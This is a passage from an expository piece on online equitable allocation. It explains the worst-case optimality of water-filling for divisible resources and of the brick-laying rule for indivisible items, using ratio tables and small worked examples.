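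Being the best rule in this sense does not mean that people get close to what was possible. If four units arrive one at a time, and one more person becomes ineligible after each arrival, water-filling gives (0.25, 0.58, 1.08, 2.08). With foresight, everyone could have had 1. *Water-Filling is Universally Minimax Optimal* derives exact worst-case ratios to the benchmark for several measures:

| Measure | Worst-case ratio for n people | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
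|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1/n | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Geometric mean | (n!)^(−1/n) | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Largest amount, when less is better | 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n | 1.50 | 2.93 | 5.19 |

With 100 people, the worst-off person may get 1 percent of the best possible minimum, and no other rule can guarantee more. The theorem therefore supports using water-filling when the planner knows nothing about future arrivals. If past data show who tends to become ineligible early, a rule that uses those data may do better on the sequences that actually occur.

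### Whole items

*Optimal Online Equitable Allocation with Indivisible Resources* (Deo-Campo Vuong, 2026) proves a similar result for indivisible items, which may arrive in batches. The feasible ways to assign each batch are the whole-number outcomes that use up the total cap of a polymatroid. The paper's brick-laying rule assigns each batch to minimize the sum of squares of everyone's totals so far. When items arrive one at a time, the rule gives each one to an eligible person who has the fewest.

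The theorem has the same two parts as the one for water-filling, but the adversary is stronger because it sees every assignment before choosing what arrives next. For any strategy the adversary uses against brick-laying, and for any other rule, the adversary has a strategy against that rule that makes the outcome at least as unequal and the hindsight benchmark at least as fair. This holds with certainty for any number of people and items. Brick-laying therefore has the smallest worst-case shortfall for every Schur-concave function, even compared with random rules.

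In one of the paper's examples, three people receive five items in two batches. Brick-laying may end with (3, 1, 1), although (2, 2, 1) was possible. After the first batch, the totals (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0) look equally good, and it becomes clear which was better only when the second batch arrives.

The proof replaces each sequence with a simpler one to show that complicated constraints don't make the worst case any worse. In (3, 1, 1), three people have at least one item, one has at least two and one has at least three. The new sequence therefore starts with three items that anyone can receive, followed by one that can go to any of the three people who already have one, and one that can go only to the person who has two. Brick-laying again ends with (3, 1, 1), and (2, 2, 1) is still possible in hindsight.

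For sequences fixed in advance, Deo-Campo Vuong shows only that brick-laying is the best deterministic rule. Random rules can do better on these sequences, even for concave functions. Suppose one item arrives that Ann or Bob could use, followed by one that only one of them can use. Under any deterministic rule, both items may go to the same person, leaving a minimum of 0. If a coin toss assigns the first item, Ann and Bob each get one item half the time, so the expected minimum is ½. An adversary who sees the result of the toss can prevent this by choosing a second item that only the person who got the first can use.
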